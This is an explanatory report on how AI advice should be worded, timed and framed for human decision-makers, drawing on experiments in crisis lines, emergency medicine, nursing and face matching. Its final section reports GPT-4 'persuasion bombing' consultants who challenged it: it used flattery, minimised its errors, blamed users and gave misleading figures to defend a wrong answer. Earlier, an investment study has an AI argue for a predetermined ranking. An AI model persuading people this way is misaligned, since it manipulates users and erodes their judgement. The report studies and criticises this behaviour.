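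Adam and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio divides the odds in one situation by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. If a clinician would send the police to 40% of white men, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.5 for African-American men compared with white men would mean odds of 1, so the clinician would send the police to 50% of African-American men.

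Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts were significantly more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. With biased recommendations, both groups were. The ratios among clinicians and non-experts were 1.54 and 1.55 for African-American men, and 1.49 and 1.72 for Muslim men. Neither group showed this disparity with biased flags.

The researchers also measured how strongly people followed the advice. Each ratio below is the odds of calling the police when the AI advised or flagged it, divided by the odds when it did not.

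| | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Recommendation, unbiased model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 | 1.18 |

An odds ratio of 2.82 means that a clinician who would otherwise call the police in 40% of cases would call them in 65%. All four ratios for recommendations are clearly above 1. Among the flags, only the unbiased model's effect on clinicians is statistically significant. Naming the action made this difference even though the instructions linked violence to calling the police, so a flag for violence already implied what to do.

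A drawback of flags is that people may ignore them even when the AI is right. Flags had no detectable effect on non-experts, whichever model produced them, so non-experts escaped the biased model's influence but also got no help from the unbiased one. Clinicians did better, since they followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent and disregarded the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found it unreasonable to call the police as often as the biased model implied. However, the margins of error around 1.57 and 0.87 overlap, so clinicians may have been less discerning than they appear. Even with the unbiased model, they followed flags less than recommendations.

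Part of the gap between recommendations and flags may come from the experiment's design. The AI recommended either the police or medical help, but it either flagged violence or showed nothing. The ratios for recommendations therefore combine two messages with opposite effects, while the ratios for flags reflect only one. Suppose "call the police" multiplied the odds by 1.66 and "send medical help" divided them by 1.66. The combined ratio would be about 2.74, the figure for clinicians with the unbiased model, but each message alone would be only slightly stronger than a flag, at 1.57. This difference in design cannot explain why the biased flags had no effect. A second flag for calls with no sign of violence would have made the comparison fairer.

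The experiment has other limits. Participants read short texts online, with no caller waiting. The summaries stated race and religion outright, which may have made people more careful and made their unaided decisions look fairer than they would be at work. The researchers measured how often people called the police, not whether they were right to, so the results cannot show which form of advice leads to better decisions overall.

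### Recommendations in emergency medicine

An experiment with emergency providers did score decisions as right or wrong, and its results look more favourable to recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers to judge 12 simulated cases built from the records of injured children. A recording presented each case in about 90 seconds, and participants had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

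In some cases they had no AI. In others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and marked the abnormal ones. In a third set, the display also showed risk predictions and recommendations after the voice finished. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The summary with recommendations improved decisions compared with no AI, with an odds ratio of 1.80 for a correct answer. The summary alone had an odds ratio of 1.26, which could easily be chance. Comparing the two displays directly gave a ratio of 1.44 in favor of including recommendations, which was not significant either. With so few participants, the experiment leaves open whether adding the recommendations helped.

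The timing of the answers gives another reason for doubt. Participants settled many answers while the voice was still talking, before any recommendation was on the screen. In the cases that would end with a recommendation, these early answers were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for the summary alone and 56% for no AI. Much of the advantage therefore existed before the recommendations appeared. In about a third of the decisions with a recommendation, participants moved on to the next case before the recommendation was visible.

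The recommendations that people did see seem to have done little harm. People who had already chosen a wrong answer switched in 15 of 66 cases (23%) when a correct recommendation appeared. Those who had chosen a right answer gave it up in only 2 of 31 cases (6%) when an incorrect recommendation appeared. These numbers are small, but they suggest that experts who have already formed a view can use a recommendation as a prompt to check it. One emergency physician said that a conflicting recommendation was useful even when it was wrong, because it made them stop and think. Adam and colleagues showed the advice together with the call, so their participants had no earlier answer to check.

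Twelve of the 35 providers said they ignored the recommendations, some because they thought the advice lacked nuance. But in interviews during the design of the display, some physicians said a risk level alone was hard to interpret. One physician who saw "medium risk" would want to know whether the AI was recommending the treatment. When the AI only flags a risk, the user has to work out what action it calls for, and may have little time to do so.

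The providers worried less about the summaries, which one provider expected to be "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues consider this lower concern a risk in itself, because a summary can stress the wrong finding or omit something important, and people may check it less carefully than a recommendation.

### Reports that mislead

A study of intensive care shows how much damage a report can do. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten past patients, some of whom had been about to need emergency care. They worked under four conditions:

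- no AI help
- a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- notes on the patient's chart that highlighted relevant data
- both the percentage and the notes

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, and they performed well if they rated emergencies high and everyone else low. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

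A loss of more than 100% means that people were, on average, less concerned about emergencies than about other patients. Suppose nurses without AI rate their concern at 8 on average for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 4 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 6.4 points. A 120% loss reverses it, so nurses rate emergencies 0.8 points below other patients. Nurses without AI easily assessed some of the patients whom the AI misjudged.

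None of this help recommended an action. A percentage risk is a descriptive flag, yet it swayed people's judgement at least as much as one would fear from a recommendation. The highlighted notes had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the percentage made no significant difference, so they did not help people notice a bad prediction. These results may differ from those for the crisis-line flags because the percentage answered almost exactly the question the nurses faced. Someone who has to rate their concern from 1 to 10 can turn "85%" into an 8 or a 9 without thinking about the patient. An organisation can create the same shortcut by attaching actions to scores. Adam and colleagues note that some courts do this when deciding whether to release people before trial.

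Another form of report lists the evidence for and against each option and makes no recommendation. It is meant to get people to test their own hypotheses against the evidence instead of accepting or rejecting an answer. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that such a system did not significantly improve decisions and that people engaged little with the evidence. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people rated houses with three kinds of AI help, and those who saw evidence for each option used it more than the other groups did. But many followed the evidence even when it pointed to a wrong answer.

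Leaving out the recommendation may still help people learn. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an earlier nutrition experiment in which people who saw only the AI's explanations learned more than people without AI, while people who got a recommendation after making their own choice did not. This is a good reason to give trainees only reports, even where recommendations would lead to more correct decisions in the short term.

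### Whether to attach a written reason

A designer who has the AI recommend an action must also decide whether it should give its reasons. A large field experiment found little support for the idea that seeing the reasons helps workers spot the AI's mistakes, such as a wrong recommendation to send the police.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, worked with MIT Solve, an organisation that runs funding competitions for social enterprises. They asked 228 people, 72 of them experts, to decide which of 48 real entries to a global health competition should go on to the next round. Participants had no AI help with some entries, and for others they saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, either alone or with a written reason.

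People with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. When the AI recommended rejection on subjective grounds, people followed it 12 points more often if it gave a reason. When the grounds were objective and people could check them against the entry, giving a reason made no significant difference. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

The extra compliance did not produce better decisions. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that AI recommendations improved on unaided screening with or without reasons, and that the reasons added nothing to quality. In the newest version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), only recommendations without reasons improved decisions, and reasons led people to reject substantially more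 entries that an expert panel would have advanced. The versions disagree about whether recommendations with reasons are better than no AI, but none of them finds that adding reasons improved decisions.

"Better" here means closer to the judgement of the panel, which had four members according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. The panel may itself undervalue unusual ideas, and nobody yet knows which rejected projects would have succeeded.

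The likely explanation is that a language model can write a fluent reason for any recommendation, including a wrong one. Lane and colleagues point out that the same process generates both the recommendation and the reason, so the reason is a plausible story, not a record of how the model reached its answer. A reader who cannot check the story can judge it only by its fluency. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, people who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, especially if it had given a reason. So although reasons persuade people who don't investigate, they may help those who do.

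Other experiments suggest that a shorter message can be safer. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes research by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people recovered from 37.5% of the AI's mistakes when they saw only its estimate of how likely it was to be right, but from 16.2% when it gave a prose explanation. The researchers first presented this as evidence that explanations persuade without helping. In a revised version, they report that the differences between the four kinds of help they tested narrowly missed statistical significance, and conclude that no single kind works best for every task.

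On the crisis line, a reason is worth adding to a recommendation if the worker can check it against the call. The worker can confirm "The caller says he is holding a knife" in a few seconds. A reason like "The overall pattern of the call suggests aggression" contains nothing specific to check and may only make the recommendation harder to refuse.

### At once, on request or after a first judgement

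The emergency providers had usually made up their minds before the AI's recommendation arrived, and they rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Designers can create that situation deliberately by delaying the advice. But Mastrianni and colleagues report that earlier studies of this approach found that people who commit to an answer first may accept less of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong, and tend to find such systems less useful.

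*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to time the AI's advice. Participants, who were not recruited for expertise, judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They pressed the key for only 27% of the pairs in that second half. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. People who asked for the answer tended to follow it, probably because they asked when they were unsure and so had trouble noticing a mistake. When they did not ask, they avoided the AI's errors but also missed correct advice that would have helped them.

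In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could choose whether to also see a score for how similar the two faces were. They did worse on the pairs where they asked for the score than on those where they did not. The researchers think that people asked when they already doubted the AI, and that the score did not persuade them to trust it when it was right. People who request extra information may therefore be looking for reasons to disagree.

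The third experiment had 86 participants. In one condition, they first judged each pair on their own, then saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs and could change their judgment. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the AI's own 92.5%. When participants saw the AI's answer immediately, their accuracy was about 92.3%, which was not significantly different from the first condition. Participants were more accurate in both conditions than without AI.

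People used the delayed advice well, switching to the AI's answer in 59% of disagreements when it was right and in 16% when it was wrong. These rates are close to those for the gentle advisor in the invented example of 100 cases. Although the AI was 92.5% accurate overall, it was right in only about 64% of these disagreements, because most of its correct answers were on pairs that people also got right.

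In the third experiment by Kokje and colleagues, delaying the AI's advice until people had made their own judgement helped when the AI was right but did not protect them when it was wrong. People rejected correct advice on 4.0% of all pairs when it was delayed, compared with 5.6% when they saw it at once. They accepted wrong advice on 0.9% of pairs when it was delayed and 2.1% when they saw it at once, but the 0.9% leaves out another 1.9% of pairs on which people made the same mistake as the AI by themselves and so never saw its answer. With these included, people shared the AI's mistakes on 2.8% of pairs when advice was delayed, more than when they saw it at once. These counts point against the paper's conclusion that holding advice back reduces overreliance but makes people reject more correct advice.

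This may be because people take an answer that appears only after a disagreement as a warning. Participants knew the rule, so they could also tell from an empty screen that the AI agreed with them, which could reassure them about a mistake they had made on their own. A crisis line that showed flags only when the worker had chosen differently would have the same problem. The evidence on wrong advice is limited, though, because each person saw only three pairs per condition on which the AI was wrong.

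Kokje and colleagues suggest delaying advice where mistakes are dangerous, as in passport control or healthcare, and giving it immediately where speed matters more. They add that if the AI is far more accurate than people, the bigger worry is that people will reject correct advice.

### A rule for choosing

The threshold in the 100-case example comes from a calculation that also works for choosing between a recommendation and a flag. Let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. Let *g* be the increase in switching to right advice when the AI recommends instead of flags, and let *h* be the increase in switching to wrong advice. The recommendation produces more correct decisions when

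p × g > (1 − p) × h, which is the same as p > h / (g + h)

If people cannot tell right advice from wrong, a recommendation increases switching to right advice (*g*) and to wrong advice (*h*) equally, so it is better than a flag when the AI is right in more than half of disagreements. If people can see the AI's mistakes and still reject them when it recommends an action, *h* is small. With *g* at 0.3 and *h* at 0.1, the AI needs to be right in more than 25% of disagreements. Recommendations do worst when people would spot a mistake in a flag but give in to the same mistake in a recommendation. With *g* at 0.1 and *h* at 0.3, the AI needs to be right in more than 75% of disagreements.

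Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If a switch to wrong advice does three times as much harm as a switch to right advice prevents, the right-hand side of the first inequality triples. If both kinds of switching increase equally, the threshold then rises from 50% to 75%.

An organisation can estimate these numbers by giving staff past cases with known outcomes, some with recommendations and some with flags. The cases must include many that the AI got wrong. Morey and colleagues advise testing people and AI together and looking separately at cases where the AI does well, cases where it struggles and cases where it fails, because an average can hide rare but severe errors.

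If the AI passes the threshold and staff have time to check its grounds, it should recommend an action and cite the fact behind it. If it falls below the threshold but staff can see its mistakes, a flag is safer. If it is often wrong in disagreements and its mistakes are hard to see, the nursing results suggest that even a flag may not be safe, and the AI should stay silent on that kind of case until it has been improved. If it is nearly always right but nobody can see its rare mistakes, recommendations will lead to the most correct decisions, but human review will catch few of the remaining errors.

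A crisis line worker can often check a sign of violence against the call, but wrongly sending the police can do grave harm. A recommendation to send the police also includes a judgement about how much danger to the crew justifies danger to the man, whereas a flag leaves that judgement to the worker. Until the line has its own data, the more cautious design is to show a flag on every call, whether or not the AI finds a risk, along with the caller's words that led to it.

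## How to word the advice

An AI can recommend the same action as an order ("You must send the police") or as a suggestion ("consider sending the police"), but the order may make a worker less willing to comply. Psychologists explain this with the theory of reactance, which researchers have since tested with robots and chatbots.

### How an order can backfire

Reactance starts with a freedom people believe they have. A crisis-line worker in charge of a call believes they can choose between the police and medical help, and "you must send the police" implies that they can't. If the worker sees this as a threat to their freedom, they get irritated and think of reasons the advice is wrong, such as the man being unarmed. They may then ignore the advice, or do the opposite to prove that they still can, which psychologists call a boomerang effect.

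Forceful advice should provoke little reactance when people don't think they have a choice, because it doesn't threaten any freedom they believe they have. For example, if the line's rules already require the police for every call that involves a gun, "You must send the police" only repeats the rule. The same words are riskier on an ambiguous call, where the worker is supposed to use their own judgement.

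In a meta-analysis of 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants, Ma, Ebesu and Dillard listed the kinds of wording that researchers had used to threaten people's freedom (reported in Petrova, 2026, *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*). The table applies those kinds of wording to the crisis line.

| Feature | Controlling | Choice-preserving |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "You must send the police" | "Consider sending the police" |
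| Absolute claim | "Calls like this always turn violent" | "Calls like this sometimes turn violent" |
| Exclamation mark | "Send the police now!" | "You could send the police now" |
| Mention of choice | "You have no other option" | "The decision is yours" |

Changing "always" to "sometimes" also changes the factual claim, so a designer should use whichever word the records support, even if it irritates people.

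Controlling messages made people feel that their freedom was under threat, and people who felt this way were more likely to become angry and mentally argue against the message. Anger and counter-arguments were related to persuasion in much the same way, which supports treating them as two parts of one reaction, called reactance. But people with more reactance were only slightly less likely to agree with the message or intend to follow it.

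A weak last link limits how much harm controlling language can do. In the simplest model, wording affects persuasion only through this chain, so its total effect is the product of the links:

effect on persuasion = (wording → threat) × (threat → reactance) × (reactance → persuasion)

With invented standardised values of 0.4, 0.6 and −0.2, the product is about −0.05, so a message one standard deviation more forceful would lower agreement by only a twentieth of a standard deviation. Most experiments are too small to detect an effect of that size. Forceful wording might also persuade people in another way, such as by conveying urgency, which could cancel out the loss.

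Results varied widely across the studies Ma and colleagues pooled. Most experiments changed several features of the wording at once, and the number of controlling features did not predict how strongly people reacted. Deleting one "must" may therefore make no difference. The studies also concerned people's own health, and people may guard their freedom more closely there than when deciding about a stranger at work.

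### Orders from robots

In *The Dominant Robot*, Roubroeks, Ham and Midden (2010) tested whether people also resent orders from a machine. Participants programmed a washing machine while a robot gave them advice. More threatening advice produced more reactance and led people to do more to reassert their freedom afterwards. Reactance explained only part of that behaviour, so the threatening wording must also have affected it in some other way.

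People reported the most anger when the robot gave highly threatening advice and expressed a goal that conflicted with theirs. This matters in workplaces because staff often have a view about why their employer bought a system. A crisis-line worker who suspects the AI is there to save money may resent "you must send medical help" more than a colleague who thinks it is there to protect callers, and rewording the message would not remove that suspicion.

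A follow-up online experiment suggested that making a machine adviser more lifelike increases reactance. People read advice on saving energy with a washing machine, either as text alone or with a still picture or short film of a robot. Both the picture and the film led to more reactance than the text alone. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) summarise this line of work in *Polite But Boring?* and note that the increase was especially large when the language was controlling.

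*The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018) compared an artificial agent that was not a robot, a robot that spoke and blinked, and a robot that also moved its head, changed its expression and varied its intonation. The most expressive robot seemed to cause more reactance, especially among people who felt involved in the task.

Cox and colleagues also describe a dietary-advice study by Ghazali and colleagues that found nearly the opposite. Commands provoked more reactance as text than when they came from a robot with nonverbal cues. A friendly face might soften a command by suggesting goodwill, or it might make the machine seem more like a person giving orders. The studies also covered different topics, and people may feel differently about advice on energy and advice on food. Because the evidence is divided, a designer who worries that a message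 is too harsh should rewrite it instead of adding a face.

### Blunt and polite chatbots

Cox and colleagues ran an experiment with a chatbot and 158 people. Participants imagined, for example, that they had high blood pressure and had decided to eat better, but now planned to have fast food for dinner. They told the chatbot their plan, and it tried to change their minds in one of three styles. The direct style told people what they should and should not do. The polite style used suggestions like "have you considered trying a lighter meal". In the third style, which the researchers call verbal leakage, the chatbot hesitated, seemed to let a criticism slip, and then corrected itself.

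Each participant used one style in two situations, one that mainly affected themselves and one, such as saving water, that affected society. Afterwards they rated the message from 1 to 7 and described in their own words how it affected their plans.

| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
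| Plan unaffected | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Would change plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The polite chatbot did better in every row of the table. Participants tended to disagree that the direct chatbot's message had angered them (an average of 2.45), but some reacted strongly. One wanted to stay up watching television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct".

That remark shows why reactance is a poor safeguard against bad advice. People react to the wording whether or not the advice is right, so an AI that irritates staff with controlling language could make them reject correct advice as well as wrong advice. The experiment cannot show how much of each they would reject, because the chatbot always recommended the behaviour that the researchers had defined as desirable.

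Polite messages often included a reason, such as that a meal with vegetables might be healthier, but one direct message told people not to buy a larger television and to save their money without saying why. Some of the advantage of politeness may therefore come from the reasons. The participants were also imagining their plans, so what they said they would do may differ from what they would actually do.

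In their comments, some people called the polite chatbot bland or said they would forget its message, and a few wanted it to be firmer. Yet the three styles got similar ratings for grabbing attention and making people think. Each person saw only two messages, so they had little time to get bored. A crisis-line worker might see hundreds of polite suggestions in a month and learn to skip them. The verbal slips were more surprising. Some people found them funny, but others felt shamed or doubted the chatbot's reliability. An AI advising on whether to send the police would be hard to take seriously if it stammered.

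A designer can also keep a direct message and add a reminder that the person may refuse. Cox and colleagues describe research by Carpenter and Pascual that compared direct requests, polite requests, and direct requests followed by a reminder such as "but you are free". The requests with the reminder seemed less threatening than the other two kinds and got more compliance, so a designer should not count the reminder as a protection for independent judgement. The format would still suit a crisis line because "Send the police. The decision is yours" takes about two seconds to read.

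Forceful styles sometimes work better. In a study that Cox and colleagues cite, people exercised harder with an impolite robot than with a polite one, which they found friendly but sometimes disingenuous. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites research by Ruijten in which a dominant style was more persuasive but less liked. People who have chosen to exercise may share the robot's goal, and the washing-machine experiment suggests that forceful advice causes less anger when goals match. This might also apply to an emergency team that wants brisk instructions, though working under pressure could also change the result.

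### Assertive phrasing and stated certainty

An AI can be assertive without giving orders. "This man is violent" leaves the worker free to choose, but it expresses no doubt. In their review, Wang and colleagues contrast two experiments on assertive phrasing. The phrasing increased reliance without increasing trust in one experiment, but had no direct effect on reliance in the other.

*You Complete Me* (Zhang, Lee and Carter, 2022) reports the experiment that found an effect. People identified objects with an AI whose knowledge ranged from the same as theirs to exactly what they lacked. According to Zhang's summary of the project, *Human-AI Teams and Complementary Expertise*, "embracing" language in the AI's explanations made people agree with it more, and "distancing" language made them agree less. The review treats embracing language as assertive.

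*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that found no direct effect. In it, 136 people identified birds in photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. The explanations were assertive, neutral or non-assertive, and some were wrong even when the AI had named the right bird.

Several differences between the experiments might explain the results. Each of Morrison's participants saw all the tones, so they may have noticed the changes and stopped paying attention to them. They could also check the AI's statements against the photograph. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the AI sometimes had information that the person lacked, so its tone was one of the few clues to whether it was right. The measures also differed. Morrison and colleagues measured appropriate reliance, which requires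 separating right advice from wrong advice. That leaves fewer cases in each group and makes a small effect harder to detect.

If assertive phrasing does increase reliance, an AI that always sounds sure will make people follow its advice more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. It is better to vary the tone with how likely the AI is to be right. Both experts and novices in Morrison and colleagues' bird experiment preferred something similar, a tone that reflected how the AI was behaving.

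The invented example of 100 cases can show how much this might help. The person would get 70 right alone, and the AI is right in 25 of the 40 cases where they disagree. Suppose the AI is confident in 20 of those 40 cases and right in 17 of them, and unsure in the other 20 and right in 8. Suppose also that people can't otherwise tell its good advice from its bad advice.

| Tone | Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | Final score |
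|---|---|---|---|
| The same every time, 60% switch | 15 | 9 | 76 |
| Assertive when confident (90% switch), hedged when unsure (30% switch) | 17.7 | 6.3 | 81.4 |

People switch in 24 cases either way, so the AI has no more influence overall. The team gains more than five correct answers because people follow the AI in cases where it is more likely to be right. If the AI used the assertive wording for a random half of its advice, the expected score would fall back to 76. The gain depends entirely on how well the AI can predict its own errors, and when a language model writes every answer in the same confident style, its wording doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong.

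An exact percentage conveys more than a tone, but it can mislead even when it is accurate. If the AI in the example reports 80% certainty every time, it is well calibrated, because it is right in 80% of all cases. But it is right in only 62.5% of the cases where the worker disagrees, so a worker who treats the 80% as the chance that they are wrong will give in too often. A system that records the worker's first answer could instead show how often the AI has been right in past disagreements.

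Designers may be reluctant to show an AI's performance figures. Morrison and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and Song in which people found an AI's advice more reasonable when it came without information about the AI's performance. When this information was provided, people found the advice more reasonable if they saw the information before making their decision rather than afterwards. A company that judges its AI by how readily people accept the advice therefore has a reason to leave the figures out, even if people would make better decisions with them.

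### Gentle wording can still have a strong influence

Softer wording does not necessarily mean weaker influence. Good evidence for this comes from the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, in which the assistant could not recommend a decision. The assistant used either a neutral or a warm tone, with or without explanations tailored to the person's job, studies or hobbies. In each of the four versions, 38% to 44% of all participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. They made up 54% to 60% of those who had approved it at first.

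Every participant talked to an AI, so we can't tell how many would have changed their answer without one. As a rough guide, 9.5% of those who first rejected the budget approved it after the chat, which suggests that people seldom switched for unrelated reasons. The experiment also differed from a workplace because the question had no correct answer and a bad choice had no consequences for participants.

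The warm assistant praised people's questions and used emojis. On a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts, the assistant moved people about 7 points less when it was only warm, or only tailored its explanations, than when it did neither. When it did both, the difference was under 4 points and might be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, and that analogies to people's hobbies may have diluted arguments unrelated to those hobbies. Neither explanation has been established, but adding warmth to make an AI more persuasive could make it less so.

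Tailoring worked very differently when Rahman and colleagues studied investment advice. They asked 240 people to rank three similar pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of what was best for the participant. It occasionally reminded people that the decision was theirs, and it was not allowed to ask them to change their ranking.

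For half of the participants, the AI connected its arguments to their income, household, age, work and values. Of these, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. They also moved further towards the AI's ranking and reported feeling more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more trustworthy, intelligent or likely to be right. In a separate comparison, matching the AI's style to participants' personalities made no reliable difference to their decisions.

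The two experiments' results on tailoring may differ because they tailored the advice to different things. The flood-barrier experiment used people's hobbies, which have no bearing on a flood-barrier budget, while the stock-picking experiment used income and age, which affect which investments suit a person. The stock-picking AI also had each participant's first ranking and the reasons for it, while the flood-barrier assistant had no information about what people had decided.

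This distinction is a reason for the crisis line's AI not to tailor its arguments to the worker at all. An investor's circumstances are relevant to their own investments, but a worker's age and values should not affect whether the police go to someone else's home. If the AI learned that one worker worried about the safety of ambulance crews and another about police violence, it could use a different argument on each to get the same decision, and both might feel that they had chosen freely.

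An AI's style can affect how well people do a task they need its help to complete. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), people had to find an embassy on a map with directions from a friendly or a direct chatbot. People who used the friendly chatbot were more satisfied. Women also completed the task more often with it than with the direct one, but men did not. Women and men did equally well with written instructions and no chatbot, so the difference probably isn't due to their skill with maps.

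Tone may not be the only cause of that result. Derner and colleagues gave both chatbots the same route, but the friendly one also repeated instructions when people seemed confused and sometimes added tips about landmarks. Repeating a misunderstood message may help a worker more than friendly wording does. The study is too narrow to justify giving women and men different versions of an advisor, but it gives good reason to check whether a new wording helps some staff more than others.

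In a team, a gentle message may become more forceful as people repeat it. Wang and colleagues describe research by Chiang and colleagues in which groups relied on an AI more than individuals did, partly because some members chose to remind the others of its suggestions. "The AI thinks it might be worth sending the police" could become "the AI says police" by the time it reaches a supervisor. A designer can reduce this risk by putting the AI's stated uncertainty in the same short sentence as its advice, which makes people more likely to repeat both.

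### Writing and testing a message

If the records justify recommending an action, a message on the crisis line could read: "Consider sending the police. The caller says he has a knife. When workers have disagreed with this advice, it has been right about 6 times in 10. The decision is yours." Workers who had chosen differently can use the figure to judge how much weight to give the AI. The message's last sentence has to be true. If supervisors question every worker who overrules the AI, staff will soon learn that the decision is not really theirs, and being told that it is may irritate them more than a plain order would.

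The best wording for a particular workplace is hard to predict, so an organisation should test different versions. Each test should change one feature, such as "consider sending" versus "you must send", and keep the facts, figures and length the same. The organisation should count how often people switch to correct advice separately from how often they switch to wrong advice.

Such tests need a lot of data. An organisation needs nearly 400 disagreements with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in switching from 50% to 60%. If workers disagree with the AI in two calls out of five, that means almost 1,000 calls per version, and several times more to examine right and wrong advice separately. Replaying past calls in training sessions would be faster and would put no caller at risk if one wording turned out badly.

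## What the AI should do when the person disagrees

Suppose the crisis line's AI recommends sending the police and the worker replies, "He sounds frightened, not violent. I'm sending medics." The AI can argue, giving more reasons each time the worker objects. It can agree that medics are the better choice. Or it can point just once to the evidence for its recommendation, such as the moment in the call when the man mentioned a knife.

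If the AI keeps arguing, it can wear down a worker who is right. If it withdraws its objection, it appears to agree, and a mistaken worker loses the warning. If it shows its evidence and then stops, some correct advice will be ignored, because a busy worker may glance at the evidence and carry on. Which of these failures does the most harm depends on how often the AI is right when workers reject its advice.

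### Disagreements that survive the first advice

In the invented example of 100 cases, gentle advice from the weaker AI settles 18 of the 40 disagreements. The AI is right in only 10 of the 22 that remain, because the person has already accepted much of its good advice. The table compares the outcomes of each response from there. It assumes that an AI that gives way does so at the first sign of disagreement, and that an AI that argues always persuades the person.

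| | AI right in 80 | AI right in 95 |
|---|---|---|
| AI right when the person first disagrees | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| AI right when the person still disagrees after gentle advice | 10 of 22 (45%) | about 11 of 14 (82%) |
| Final score if the AI gives way | 70 | 70 |
| Final score if it shows its evidence and stops | 82 | about 86 |
| Final score if it argues and always wins | 80 | 95 |

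When the weaker AI argues, it corrects 10 mistakes and creates 12, while the stronger AI corrects about 11 and creates two or three. An organisation that wants its AI to argue should therefore first check how often the AI is right when people still disagree after its advice.

An AI has good reason to become less certain when someone contradicts it. In the same figures, the weaker AI's chance of being right falls from 80% to 62.5% when the person disagrees, and to 45% when the person has considered the advice and still disagrees. But if the person only repeats the same objection, the AI learns little more, so it should not keep becoming less certain.

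### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

The best-known study of an AI that argues took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Consultants received interview notes and business data about a fictional company with three clothing brands, and had to write a memo to the chief executive recommending one brand for investment. They could use GPT-4 as they wished. According to State of AI, a consultant's research site, the researchers deliberately set a task beyond GPT-4's abilities.

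Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports that when some consultants checked GPT-4's facts, pointed out inconsistencies or proposed alternatives, it defended its original answer more intensely the more they pushed. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and describe three stages. GPT-4 first added statistics and other information that supported its recommendation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* notes that consultants had not requested much of this material and could find it overwhelming. If they pressed further, GPT-4 apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. If they still objected, it used a wider mix of arguments, and the exchange came to resemble a sales pitch.

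To analyse the conversations, the researchers logged every exchange, 4,339 prompts in all, and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. They identified 14 tactics and grouped them under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

- **Credibility:** GPT-4 apologised for an error but called it minor, displayed its calculations, or blamed the user for not supplying data.
- **Logic:** it offered comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported its first answer, even when the data behind them were weak.
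- **Emotion:** it praised the consultant, copied their wording, and used "we" as though the two were partners.

Accounts of the study give different sizes, apparently because they count different groups. Walsh reports 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244. According to Walsh's companion article, *3 ways to use AI*, 244 consultants did the three-brand task with GPT-4. The 72 are those who tried to validate its answers, and they were presumably among the 244, since the firm, task and model match. The finding about persuasion therefore concerns 72 people.

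The study can show what GPT-4 wrote when consultants challenged it, but not how much its arguing harmed their decisions. No group worked with a version that gave way or stopped arguing, and the classification covers GPT-4's replies, not the consultants' reasons for accepting them. The researchers also did not randomly assign consultants to challenge GPT-4 gently or hard. Those who pushed hardest probably had longer conversations, which may have become more intense for other reasons. Because GPT-4 did the task badly, the study also provides little evidence about how it defends correct answers.

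A consultant who asks GPT-4 to justify a figure wants to see the calculation, but the classification counts showing it as an appeal to credibility. An honest advisor that showed its evidence might therefore also score as persuasive. The bad cases differ because GPT-4 kept adding support for a conclusion that the consultant had given it good reason to change.

Skills4Good AI, a company that sells training in AI use, counts 132 validation attempts. If all of them came from the 72 consultants, each consultant made fewer than two on average. One attempt could include several messages, but the evidence for the later stages of escalation may still come from only a few conversations.

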